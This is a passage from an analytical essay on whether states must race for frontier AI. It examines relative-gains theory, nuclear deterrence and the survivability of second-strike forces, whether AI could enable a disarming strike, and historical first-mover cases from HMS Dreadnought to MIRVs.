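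The example with C assumes that A fears both rivals equally, which a realist would question. If A's worry is split unequally between them, A still accepts the deal at k = 2 unless B accounts for more than 90 percent of it. Adding a third state therefore helps even if A fears B much more than C, which supports Snidal's argument. But if A hardly worries about C at all, adding C doesn't change its decision. A realist could therefore accept that having more states generally weakens the concern with relative gains, and still expect that concern to be strong between the United States and China.

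Grieco was kinder to Powell. He called Powell's model constructive but objected that it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. The Open University course describes one possible source, the fear of depending on another state that could exploit the dependence. China and the United States have both long worried about their access to oil for this reason. A country whose companies and armed forces relied on another country's AI models might worry that its supplier would cut off access in a dispute, even if neither side would consider going to war.

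Powell responded by discussing the value of alternative assumptions about states' preferences and constraints. His approach can account for the fear of dependence fairly easily. A threat to cut off supplies replaces the threat of attack, and what matters is how much the supplier would lose by carrying it out. On this reading, Grieco's objection shows that relative gains stop mattering only when other kinds of coercion, as well as force, would badly hurt the state that uses them. It does not show that states value being ahead for its own sake. Even if nuclear weapons made war unthinkable, a state could still fear a relative loss because its rival could coerce it in other ways with little harm to itself.

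### Fearon: how arming makes peace less attractive

Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, restated Powell's point in a model in which states also choose how much to arm. In each period, two states decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. Arms help them deter attacks, take territory, and influence disputes that they settle without fighting. Both would save money by limiting their military competition, but neither can cut its forces so far that the other would rather attack. Fearon calls this limit the "war constraint". As in Powell's model, the risk of an attack limits how far the states cooperate.

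Fearon adds a feedback loop, in which spending on arms makes peace worth less and so gives states more reason to attack. Suppose each state produces 100 units a year and spends 20 of them on arms, so peace is worth 80 a year to each. A state that attacks has a 50 percent chance of taking over both economies, after which it needs no arms, and otherwise it loses everything. War damage also costs it 25 units a year. An attack is therefore worth 75 a year on average (half of 200, minus 25), so both states keep the peace. If each spent 30 on arms instead, peace would be worth only 70, and both would prefer to attack. Either state could buy more arms to worsen the other's odds, but then peace would be worth even less to the state that bought them.

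Unlike the usual security dilemma, this waste would arise even if states knew each other's intentions, so reassurance would not be enough to remove it. The loop requires the arms to be a burden in peacetime. A large military programme with no civilian use would have the effect Fearon describes, but AI that also earned money for its owner would lower the value of peace less, or even raise it.

A related question is whether technology favours the attacker or the defender. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, from the research organisation GovAI, uses a model of arming and attacking to question the common view that a greater advantage for the attacker always makes states worse off. In the model, states do best when the defender has a large advantage, because attacks are difficult and a small amount of arms deters them. As the attacker's advantage grows, states' welfare falls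 and then partly recovers, although war becomes likely when that advantage is very large. If this is right, a modest shift towards attack could leave states worse off than a large one, so knowing that AI favours attackers would not show how much harm it does.

### When step 1 holds

Step 1, that a state's security depends on its relative power, holds only under certain conditions. One is that a rival can use its gains against the state. If an agreement gave Chinese hospitals better software for reading scans, that software would be hard to turn into a threat. AI agents that were better at finding software flaws would be much easier to turn into one. Because frontier models are general-purpose, negotiators may struggle to write an agreement that shares only the harmless capabilities.

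A state also has to gain more from using its advantage than it loses. Whether it does depends on the kind of conflict, so step 1 can hold for one contest between two states and fail for another. A state that invades a nuclear-armed country could lose its own cities. Stealing secrets or breaking into a power company's network is far less risky, so a government could reasonably worry about being behind in cyberattacks while feeling safe from conquest. Small differences in strength also have to matter, and it is not yet clear how decisive an AI lead would be in either kind of contest.

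States care more about relative gains when they have only one serious rival, because they can't make up for losing ground to that rival by gaining on others. Frontier AI is close to this situation, at least from Washington's point of view, but relative gains would matter less if other countries became serious competitors.

Finally, the rival must be unable to make a believable promise not to exploit its gain, and the two sides must be unable to divide the benefits more evenly. If they can divide them evenly, a state can cooperate and still protect its relative position. In the example in which war costs 2 units, if B insists on gaining 5 to A's 3, there is no deal and B stays at 10 units. If B accepts an even split, it has 14.

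## When an absolute level of force is enough

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for step 1, because they can make a weak state safe from a strong one. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of that of the United States, and its economy is tiny compared with either. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country this weak would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Today North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. Fearon gives this example in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

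Fearon takes his explanation from the strategist Thomas Schelling. Tanks have to beat an enemy's army before they can threaten its capital, so their value depends on how many tanks the enemy has. Nuclear weapons can destroy the enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Once a state can do that even after suffering a surprise attack, more weapons may add little to its safety, whatever the ratio between the two arsenals.

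### The assured-destruction criterion

In the 1960s, American officials tried to decide how much destruction was enough. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* for the 1968 budget, Robert McNamara wrote that the United States needed a capability for "assured destruction", meaning a "clear and unmistakable ability" to destroy Soviet or Chinese society even after a surprise attack.

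Officials decided that this meant being able to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 50 percent of Soviet industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* takes these figures from a book by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon office that did the calculations. That office estimated that 100 warheads reaching the Soviet Union, each with the force of a million tons of TNT, would kill about 37 million people (15 percent of the population) and destroy 59 percent of industry. Another 100 would raise those shares only to 21 and 72 percent. So 200 delivered warheads met the criterion, and more would have added little for their cost.

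As Enthoven and Smith said, the criterion was a judgement about what would deter Soviet leaders. Some leaders might give up an attack to save a single city, while a reckless one might accept far more damage. North Korea's security suggests that a much smaller threat can prevent an invasion, at least when the stronger side has only a limited interest in winning.

The United States had a large relative lead in 1966. By McNamara's figures, it had 934 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 310–364, and 512 submarine launchers to the Soviets' 121–136. McNamara still rejected the goal of keeping American deaths very low even in the heaviest possible Soviet attack and no matter what the Soviet Union built in response. He thought achieving it would be very expensive and probably impossible.

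The political scientist Robert Jervis later argued that superiority becomes meaningless once each side can absorb an attack and still destroy the other. In earlier wars, a country that defeated the enemy's forces also protected its own people. With nuclear weapons, the side with more warheads can do more damage but cannot save its own cities. Jervis therefore expected the outcome of a confrontation to depend mainly on how much risk each side is willing to run, which depends on how much it cares about the issue.

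### Counting the warheads that survive

A state's second-strike capability depends on how many of its warheads survive, so a large disadvantage in numbers can be less dangerous than a small one. Suppose state B has 1,000 warheads of the 1960s type, and state A attacks first with everything it has. A has 1,200 warheads if B's disadvantage is small and 5,000 if it is large. Each of A's warheads has a 70 percent chance of destroying the silo it targets, each silo holds one warhead, and A cannot find submarines at sea. A quarter of B's surviving warheads then fail to reach their targets.

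| B's forces | A's warheads | B's warheads that survive | B's warheads that reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at sea, 700 in silos | 1,200 | 405 | 304 |
| 300 at sea, 700 in silos | 5,000 | 300 | 225 |
| 1,000 in silos | 1,200 | 258 | 194 |
| 1,000 in silos | 5,000 | 2 | 2 |

If B has submarines, it can deliver more than 200 warheads even when A outnumbers it five to one. If all of B's warheads are in silos, it can deliver slightly fewer than 200 when A has only 20 percent more warheads, and it has almost nothing left when A has 5,000. So the ratio between the arsenals hardly affects B's safety if B has submarines, but decides it if B relies on silos alone.

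McNamara's cost estimates show the same pattern. He compared the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of missile payload that would survive a Soviet attack and work. For the silo-based Minuteman II, the cost was $6.9 million if the attack was light and $62 million if it was heavy. For the submarine-based Polaris, it was $31.8 million in both cases. Only the cost of the silo-based deterrent therefore depended on what the Soviet Union bought.

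A state below the threshold can also try to reach it. McNamara considered what would happen if the Soviet Union spent heavily on large missiles and missile defences. A cautious Soviet planner might then expect to kill less than 10 percent of Americans after an American first strike. If that seemed too little, the Soviet Union could disperse its missiles, defend their silos or make them mobile. These measures would leave less money for the large missiles and defences that threatened the United States.

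### Whether superiority wins crises

A secure deterrent may stop an invasion without giving a state equal influence in a crisis. Fearon compares a conflict between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the winner. He compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few weapons. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

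Superiority could still help if it made war less terrible for one side. Suppose getting its way is worth 10 units to each of two states, A and B, while war would do 40 units of harm to A and 80 to B. A does better by standing firm as long as the chance of war is below 20 percent (10/50), but B should give in once it exceeds 11 percent (10/90). If getting its way is worth 30 units to B, however, B will accept a risk of up to 27 percent, and A will give in first. If the stakes are again 10 units for each but war would do 95 units of harm to A and 100 to B, their limits are 9.5 and 9.1 percent, so A's superiority gives it almost no advantage. Jervis in effect argues that two states with secure deterrents are in this last situation.

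Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, also starts from this competition in risk-taking, which theorists call brinkmanship, but concludes that superiority matters. In a later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he analysed 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in high-stakes crises, using data on their arsenal sizes and delivery vehicles. He found that the superior side was over ten times more likely than the other side to achieve its basic goals.

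That is a large effect from a small sample. The 52 pairings are not independent, because one crisis can supply several of them. Kroenig also cannot assign arsenals to states at random. A state with more warheads may have a larger navy, richer allies or a stronger position near the place in dispute, and any of these could help it prevail.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a less favourable conclusion about nuclear coercion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same journal in January 2013. They studied more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. Threats by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats by other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing what is in dispute, and using them would have serious consequences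 for the side making the threat.

The main problem with their study is that states choose when to make threats. If a weak country gives in as soon as it learns what a nuclear state wants, the nuclear state has no need to threaten it, and the sample includes only the more stubborn cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this selection, but statistical corrections depend on assumptions about cases that researchers cannot observe. Kroenig argued with them publicly that spring in a series of posts that included *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013).

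The two results are easier to reconcile than that quarrel suggests. Kroenig compared nuclear states with larger and smaller arsenals, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear states with non-nuclear ones. A state can also achieve its goals in a crisis by keeping what it already has, which is usually easier than making a rival give something up. American superiority might therefore have helped the United States hold its position in some crises without enabling it to coerce others at will. Fearon notes that this superiority has not given Washington any noticeable ability to make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons.

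Other scholars have questioned whether the size of an arsenal is what counts. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev revisit Kroenig's question in *Survivability Not Superiority* and, as the title indicates, put more weight on whether weapons would survive an attack. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* also casts doubt on the view that competing for superiority pays, and its findings hold for several measures of the nuclear balance. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests why studies disagree so much. Crises work in different ways, so results depend on which cases researchers pick and how they code them.

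Kroenig's evidence is enough to show that the claim "superiority never matters" is too strong. It supports step 1 much more weakly, because a state that sometimes backs down in a crisis may still be safe from conquest.

### Whether AI could make a disarming strike possible

AI would strengthen step 1 considerably if it let one nuclear state disarm another. One worry is that AI could help a state hunt down submarines and mobile launchers, or build a perfect missile defence. Rendall and colleagues attribute this worry to Aschenbrenner and to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, among others. AI might also attack command systems, the communications leaders use to order a launch. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes Aschenbrenner's wider claim that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage".

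In the example with 300 warheads at sea, suppose A has 5,000 warheads and AI lets it destroy 90 percent of B's submarines. B can then deliver only about 22 warheads. That is far below the 1960s criterion, though A might still be unwilling to risk losing 22 cities. Suppose instead that the submarines stay hidden but A's missile defence stops half of what B fires. B can then deliver about 112 warheads, and it would need about 533 to survive A's attack in order to deliver 200. How much force is enough would again depend on what the rival had built.

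Fearon doubts that AI could do either of these things reliably. To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to destroy many submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole attack beforehand. Even if an attack needed only 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the whole attack would succeed only 37 percent of the time. AI could improve each step, but Fearon doubts that it could give a leader a trustworthy estimate of the overall chance of success.

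He also lists ways the defender can make the task harder. It can build many decoys, which AI could make more convincing. If AI-assisted sensors could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, the United States could move its missile submarines into Lake Superior, Russia into Lake Baikal and China into Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the rival's anti-submarine forces. Rendall and colleagues note that AI might in some respects make nuclear weapons more likely to survive.

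Missile defence is even harder, in Fearon's view. An attacker can overwhelm defences with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid using missiles altogether by smuggling small bombs into a country or using undersea drones near its ports. Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel long distances by itself.

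Fearon recommends defending command systems against attack by separating them more thoroughly from outside networks and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. A successful cyberattack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with physical strikes or overthrow the government.

Technical work supports part of this case. Fearon draws on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining data from all the necessary sensors may be too hard for any computer, including a quantum one. In a 2025 working paper for the research organisation RAND, Geist and Alvin Moon discuss how physics and the difficulty of some computations would limit even superintelligent machines. Such limits would constrain what an attacker can calculate, but they don't guarantee that a particular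 country's submarines are safe, because an attacker might accept a rougher answer than a perfect strike requires.

Fearon's argument is weakest on timing. He assumes that the defender has arranged its forces well and can respond to new threats, but the response may be slow. When McNamara considered ordering ten extra missile submarines in the 1967 budget year, he expected the first five in 1971. He also thought the United States might not notice some new Soviet missile programmes until about three years before they reached significant strength. AI could improve faster than that, and with fewer visible signs. But an attacker that suddenly learned to track submarines would still have to build and deploy sensors and weapons, which would give its rival some time to respond. Cyberattacks need less new hardware, so protecting command systems would be most urgent.

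Some people think that arguments of this kind underestimate superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues report a comparison to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon accepts that he has no countermeasure if AI can control the minds of a rival's leaders, but he objects to assuming that AI could have any power that physics permits. On that assumption, no policy could protect anyone, and racing would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

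### The fear of being disarmed

Even a false belief that AI can disarm a country could be dangerous. In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel forced to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. A similar fear could lead a state to attack a rival's AI programme before the capability existed.

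Suppose a nuclear war would do 100 units of damage to a country if the enemy struck first and 95 if the country struck first itself. It should wait unless it is more than 95 percent sure that the enemy is about to attack. If its leaders think, rightly or wrongly, that AI has made striking first effective enough to reduce the damage to 60, the threshold falls to 60 percent. Their rival can make the same calculation, and each side has more reason to expect an attack because it knows the other's threshold has fallen.

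Fearon thinks leaders are unlikely to plan a first strike just because AI seems to have improved their chances. He worries more about this kind of mutual fear in an intense crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker state that is losing ground might hand launch decisions to a machine, so that the state could still retaliate if an attack killed its leaders or cut off their orders. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating these decisions. Automation would make the state harder to disarm, but an error in the machine could start a war.

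Fear can also lead to safer choices. McNamara believed that the Soviet Union feared an American first strike, just as the United States feared a Soviet one, and that this explained why the Soviets were dispersing their missiles in hardened silos and taking an interest in mobile ones. A country whose missiles can survive an attack has less reason to fire them in a hurry, which also makes its rival safer. A government that uses AI to get better at finding a rival's submarines may therefore increase the danger to itself, even if it never intends to attack them.

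### Conflicts below the nuclear threshold

A secure deterrent protects the interests for which a state would credibly risk nuclear war. It may do little to protect a remote island or a disputed stretch of border, where relative conventional strength can still decide who has control. Fearon expects that the first states to exploit AI on the battlefield may be able to seize or hold such marginal territory. He also considers a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early on. The same measures that protect nuclear missiles, such as mobile launchers and submarines, would make the American forces harder to hit.

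Fearon guesses that if both sides have advanced AI, defenders would gain more, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross ground. Cyberattacks could also discourage attacks, because commanders who suspect that an enemy has got into their systems cannot be confident that a complicated offensive will work. But if only one side could protect its own systems while disabling its enemy's, it might temporarily gain a large conventional advantage.

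Even then, an army would have to turn AI's ideas into weapons and working units. Fearon suspects that the most important military advantage may go to the country that uses AI to make its defence industry far more productive, and that doing so would depend more on the country's government and society than on the AI itself.

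## What states gained from fielding a weapon first

An AI advantage on the battlefield may be brief, because rivals usually copy or counter a new weapon within a few years. Step 3 of the argument for racing can still hold if the leader can turn a short lead into something that lasts.

The most direct way to use a temporary lead is to win a war already under way. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and Japan announced its surrender within days. The Soviet Union had also just entered the war against Japan, and historians still argue about whether the bombs or the Soviet entry mattered more to Japan's decision.

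A state can also take something hard to win back, such as an island or a province. The other side then has to attack to recover it, and attackers usually need more strength than defenders. The conqueror may therefore keep what it took even after its weapons no longer give it an advantage.

Bargaining under threat brings smaller losses than fighting, but a rival that expects the lead to end can wait. Suppose the rival would lose 5 units a year for 20 years by giving in, or 100 units in all, and 1,000 units if it were attacked. If the lead will last four years, the rival is better off holding out unless it thinks the chance of an attack in that time is above 10 percent.

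A leading state can try to set rules or form alliances that outlast its lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which gave five countries a permanent legal status because they started early. A state can also learn from using a weapon. German commanders found faults in their mechanised units in Poland in September 1939 and corrected many of them before attacking France in May 1940. This benefit is smaller when everyone can see the weapon in use, because rivals can learn by watching.

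### HMS Dreadnought, 1906

Before 1906, a typical battleship had four heavy guns and many lighter ones. HMS Dreadnought, which entered service with Britain's Royal Navy in December 1906, had ten 12-inch guns, and its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the navy, wanted Britain to have such a ship before any other country.

Other navies were already moving toward ships armed mainly with heavy guns. According to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*, the Japanese and the Americans began thinking about such ships in 1904. Japan laid down the Satsuma in 1905 and meant to give it twelve 12-inch guns, but a shortage of barrels left it with four. The United States laid down the South Carolina in December 1906.

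Germany, Britain's main rival, put its first dreadnought into service in October 1909, so Britain had a lead of about 34 months. It did not use that time to attack Germany or extract concessions, and gaining the lead meant giving up part of its existing superiority. According to The National Interest's *HMS Dreadnought Made All Other Battleships Obsolete*, Britain led foreign fleets by 25 first-class battleships when HMS Dreadnought entered service, but by only one in the new class. 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016) notes that both contemporaries and historians have criticised Fisher for throwing this advantage away.

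When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. It had stayed in first place throughout by building more ships than Germany. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, an essay on military competition in AI, treats this naval race as a classic arms race, in which countries spend more and more, often for little or no gain over each other.

The criticism of Fisher is fair only if Britain's older fleet would have kept its value had he waited. That seems unlikely, because Japan and the United States were already planning similar ships. If either had gone first, Britain's old battleships would have lost their value anyway, and Britain would have had to catch up. Fisher's early start was therefore valuable because it kept Britain from falling behind, but it did not make Britain more dominant than before. Dreadnought itself did little in the First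 World War. It rammed and sank a German submarine in March 1915, and was being refitted during the Battle of Jutland, the largest naval battle of the war.

### German armour, 1940

In May 1940 Germany had about 2,400 tanks in the west, while its opponents had about 4,000, and many French tanks had thicker armour. Germany led in how it organised and used its tanks. In their CSET paper, Daniels and Chang describe its methods, known as Blitzkrieg, as a new way of using motorised vehicles and radios. Germany formed its first panzer divisions, which combined tanks with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers, in October 1935, about four years before France formed its first similar armoured divisions in January 1940. The French cavalry, however, had been building mechanised divisions since the mid-1930s.

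Germany attacked on 10 May, aiming to defeat France quickly and force Britain to make peace. Its main armoured force came through the Ardennes forest, crossed the river Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, trapping the best Allied armies in Belgium and northern France. France signed an armistice on 22 June. Germany had fewer tanks but concentrated them against one part of the enemy at a time, as in the Lanchester example where 80 units beat 100 that were split into two groups.

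Germany gained far more from its lead than Britain had gained from the Dreadnought. It occupied northern France and the Atlantic coast, and used French factories and raw materials for four years. But its tanks could not cross the Channel, and Britain fought on.

Germany's conquests lasted longer than its lead in armoured warfare. Soviet forces stopped the German army outside Moscow in December 1941, and at Kursk in July 1943 they used deep defences to hold off a concentrated armoured attack. Germany held most of France until the summer of 1944. By then it had attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, and the coalition against it had learned to fight with armour and was producing many more tanks. By May 1945 Germany had lost all the territory it had taken.

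Germany's lead probably explains only part of its victory in France. French commanders had sent their best mobile forces into Belgium and left the Ardennes thinly defended, so the German attack hit where they were weakest. Against a different French deployment, the same tanks and methods might have achieved much less.

### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 16 July 1945, when it tested its first, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that Americans put tremendous resources into predicting when other countries would build the bomb. The Soviet test still surprised everyone, including those whose predictions were roughly right.

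For most of those four years, the United States had few bombs and struggled to deliver them. Paul Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States* puts the stockpile at 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The entire 1949 stockpile had the explosive force of about 4.2 million tons of TNT, which is 2 percent of the force of the 200 delivered warheads that American officials considered enough in the 1960s.

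Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry atomic bombs, and they needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. Assembly teams could prepare two bombs a day, so preparing all 50 bombs in the 1948 arsenal would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack. None of the crews hit the target, and about half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet away, too far for a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima to destroy it. The American nuclear threat was thus weakest when the country's lead in time was longest, and the arsenal became substantial only as the monopoly was ending.

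**Restraint.** Avey argues that even this small arsenal made the Soviet Union more careful. Soviet leaders belittled the bomb in public, but Stalin told his scientists that Hiroshima had shaken the world and broken the balance of power. In 1950 he worried that even a few bombs could destroy Moscow. During the monopoly he also backed away from several confrontations. He dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran by May 1946, and stopped pressing Turkey for control of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean.

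The hardest test of the American nuclear monopoly came on 24 June 1948, when the Soviet Union completed its blockade of the land routes to the Western sectors of Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Stalin wanted to stop the United States, Britain and France from creating a West German state, or at least to drive them out of the city. The monopoly did not prevent the blockade, but Stalin ran it cautiously. His forces did not prepare for a wider war or jam the radars on which the Western airlift relied. Soviet officers kept helping to manage the air routes, and the Soviets let food and coal reach the Western sectors from their zone. When the airlift succeeded, Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 and reaffirmed the Western right of access. The Western powers went ahead with the new German state.

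Stalin had other reasons for caution. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the war, and the American economy was much larger. Avey concedes there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin. The United States sent only one nuclear signal, moving sixty B-29 bombers to Britain in July 1948, but these could not carry atomic bombs, and Soviet leaders probably knew it. They had been just as careful before the bombers arrived.

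Given the balance of armies, Stalin's caution is harder to explain without the bomb. The United States had the equivalent of two combat divisions in Germany, while the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and far more at home. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun the continent in about six months, and some analyses estimated two. The evidence supports the claim that the American nuclear monopoly contributed to Soviet restraint, but not that it was the only or main cause.

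**Concessions.** The monopoly did much less to help the United States win concessions from Moscow. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe throughout these years. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes American leaders in 1945 as eager to show the world that they had something special. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London that September, the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, took a hard line to show that the bomb did not intimidate him.

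Avey agrees with the historian David Holloway that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force but also less willing to compromise, for fear of seeming weak. The same threat could easily have had both effects. A Soviet government that feared atomic war had good reason not to attack, but conceding to one threat would have invited more.

**The Baruch Plan.** The United States also tried to secure lasting rules. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous atomic activities and inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls worked, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs before setting up controls, and it refused to give up its veto.

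Each government wanted the other to take the bigger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after disarming, the Americans would have known how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

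A fairer plan might have failed too. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue in their book that Stalin would have stopped at nothing to get his own bomb. In their account, Truman was willing to consider cooperation at first, but found that pursuing it would be political suicide, especially once the public learned about Soviet atomic spies.

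**Preventive war.** Some Americans wanted to use the nuclear lead before it ran out by waging a preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects its rival to be more dangerous later. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea became widespread after 1945, but that leaders often only hinted at it because striking first offended a powerful American ideal. But in August 1950, a year after the first Soviet nuclear test, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to secure peace. The administration disowned his speech.

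Besides raising moral objections, a preventive war might have failed to remove the danger. Suppose a war now would do 30 units of harm and a nuclear war later would do 100. If a war now were certain to remove the danger, fighting it would reduce expected harm whenever the chance of the later war exceeded 30 percent. If it had only an even chance of removing the danger, that threshold would rise to 60 percent.

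American planners had reason to doubt that they could win a war against the Soviet Union quickly. According to Holloway, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country. Under American war plans, the United States would first withdraw its forces from continental Europe, bomb the Soviet Union slowly with the few weapons available, and then raise a huge army to fight its way back. A preventive war would therefore have exposed Western Europe to the conquest that American policy was trying to prevent. Most senior officials did not expect the Soviet Union to start a war deliberately, so they had little reason to take that risk.

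### Multiple-warhead missiles, 1970

Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States first tested them in August 1968 and began deploying them in 1970 on the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads. The Soviet Union began testing them in 1973 and deployed its first missiles with MIRVs in 1974, about four years after the United States.

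According to Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped MIRVs would overwhelm the defences around Moscow and restore American superiority. The United States had stopped at 1,054 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union went on building, and MIRVs offered a cheap way to put two or three times as many warheads on the same missiles. The Pentagon also saw them as a bargaining tool. According to Krepon, in *Why MIRV?*, a senior defence official, Foster, told Congress that they would help the American position in the arms talks.

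In 1972 the American lead looked valuable. Kissinger's deputy counted about 5,900 American missile warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. The first strategic arms agreement, signed that year, allowed the Soviet Union more missiles than the United States but did not restrict MIRVs. Kissinger told senators that the competition would now be in technology, where the United States had a significant advantage.

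But Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. In 1969, the American arms control agency had warned that 400 heavy SS-9 missiles could launch 3,200 accurate warheads, more than all 1,054 American missiles could carry with three warheads each. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reports that by 1978–79 the Soviet Union had almost 500 land-based missiles with multiple warheads, carrying more than 3,000 warheads in total, while the American land-based force had about 2,200. The United States still had more strategic warheads overall. MIRVs had nevertheless made the follower's large missiles more valuable, which differs from the Dreadnought's effect of devaluing the leader's old ships.

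MIRVs also made it more attractive to strike first. If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo, it uses up two single-warhead missiles for every missile it destroys, but one missile carrying ten warheads can destroy five. In the late 1970s many Americans believed that 210 of the Soviet Union's 1,400 land-based missiles would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of the American ones. Belief in this "window of vulnerability" helped justify new American weapons, including the MX missile.

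Podvig used Soviet archives to show that the window of vulnerability never existed. American intelligence expected half the warheads from new Soviet missiles to land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. In Soviet tests the figure was about 400 metres, and that difference matters a great deal when the target is a hardened silo. By his estimate, the Soviet force barely reached the feared capability in 1991, a decade after American intelligence said it had. He also finds that Soviet planners were mainly trying to build missiles that would survive an attack. The United States was safer than its leaders believed, but it spent heavily to counter a danger that its own innovation had made plausible.

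A ban might have prevented this. In 1969 Gerard Smith, Nixon's arms control director, proposed that both sides stop testing MIRVs and give up missile defences. Satellites or radar could detect test flights, but nobody could count the warheads inside a deployed missile without inspecting it, so a ban had to come before testing was complete. Nixon forbade Smith to put the proposal to the Soviets. In 1970 the White House offered a ban with on-site inspections, which it expected Moscow to reject. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, thought the Americans made little effort because their MIRVs were ready and Soviet testing had not begun, according to his memoirs as quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy.

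Four years later Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought through the implications of "a MIRVed world" more carefully, but Arms Control Wonk (2016) argues that he and the other main participants knew what would happen. Kissinger's bargaining position had also weakened. In March 1974 he tried to get the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to accept fewer MIRVed missiles than the United States had, but Brezhnev insisted on equal limits. That November the two governments provisionally agreed on a limit of 1,320 each.

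An earlier offer might not have worked. Kieninger thinks the United States missed a chance, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted Smith's proposal. The records Podvig uses show that the Soviet Union had begun developing its first MIRVed missiles in 1969 and 1970, so it would have had to stop work already under way. But Potter (1977) called it a myth that the chance for an effective ban had passed by then.

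The United States eventually gave up much of this innovation in its land-based missiles. *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that it retired its last ten-warhead Peacekeeper, formerly called the MX, in 2005. *The Second Coming of MIRVs* (Peterson, 2016) reports that the Obama administration also reduced the Minuteman III to a single warhead to give other countries less incentive to strike first.

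### Which gains lasted

| Case | Lead in fielding | What the leader sought | What it obtained | How the lead ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Dreadnought | 34 months over Germany | A better battleship before other navies had one | An early start in the new class, but a smaller margin over rivals | Germany built its own, and Britain had to outbuild it |
| German armour | About 4 years in forming armoured divisions | A quick victory in the west | The defeat of France and four years of occupation | Its enemies adapted and produced more tanks |
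| Atomic monopoly | Just over 4 years | Soviet restraint, concessions and international controls | Probably some restraint, few concessions and no controls | The Soviet Union tested a bomb |
| MIRVs | About 4 years | More warheads and a stronger hand in arms talks | More warheads for a few years, then equal limits | The Soviet Union deployed its own on larger missiles |

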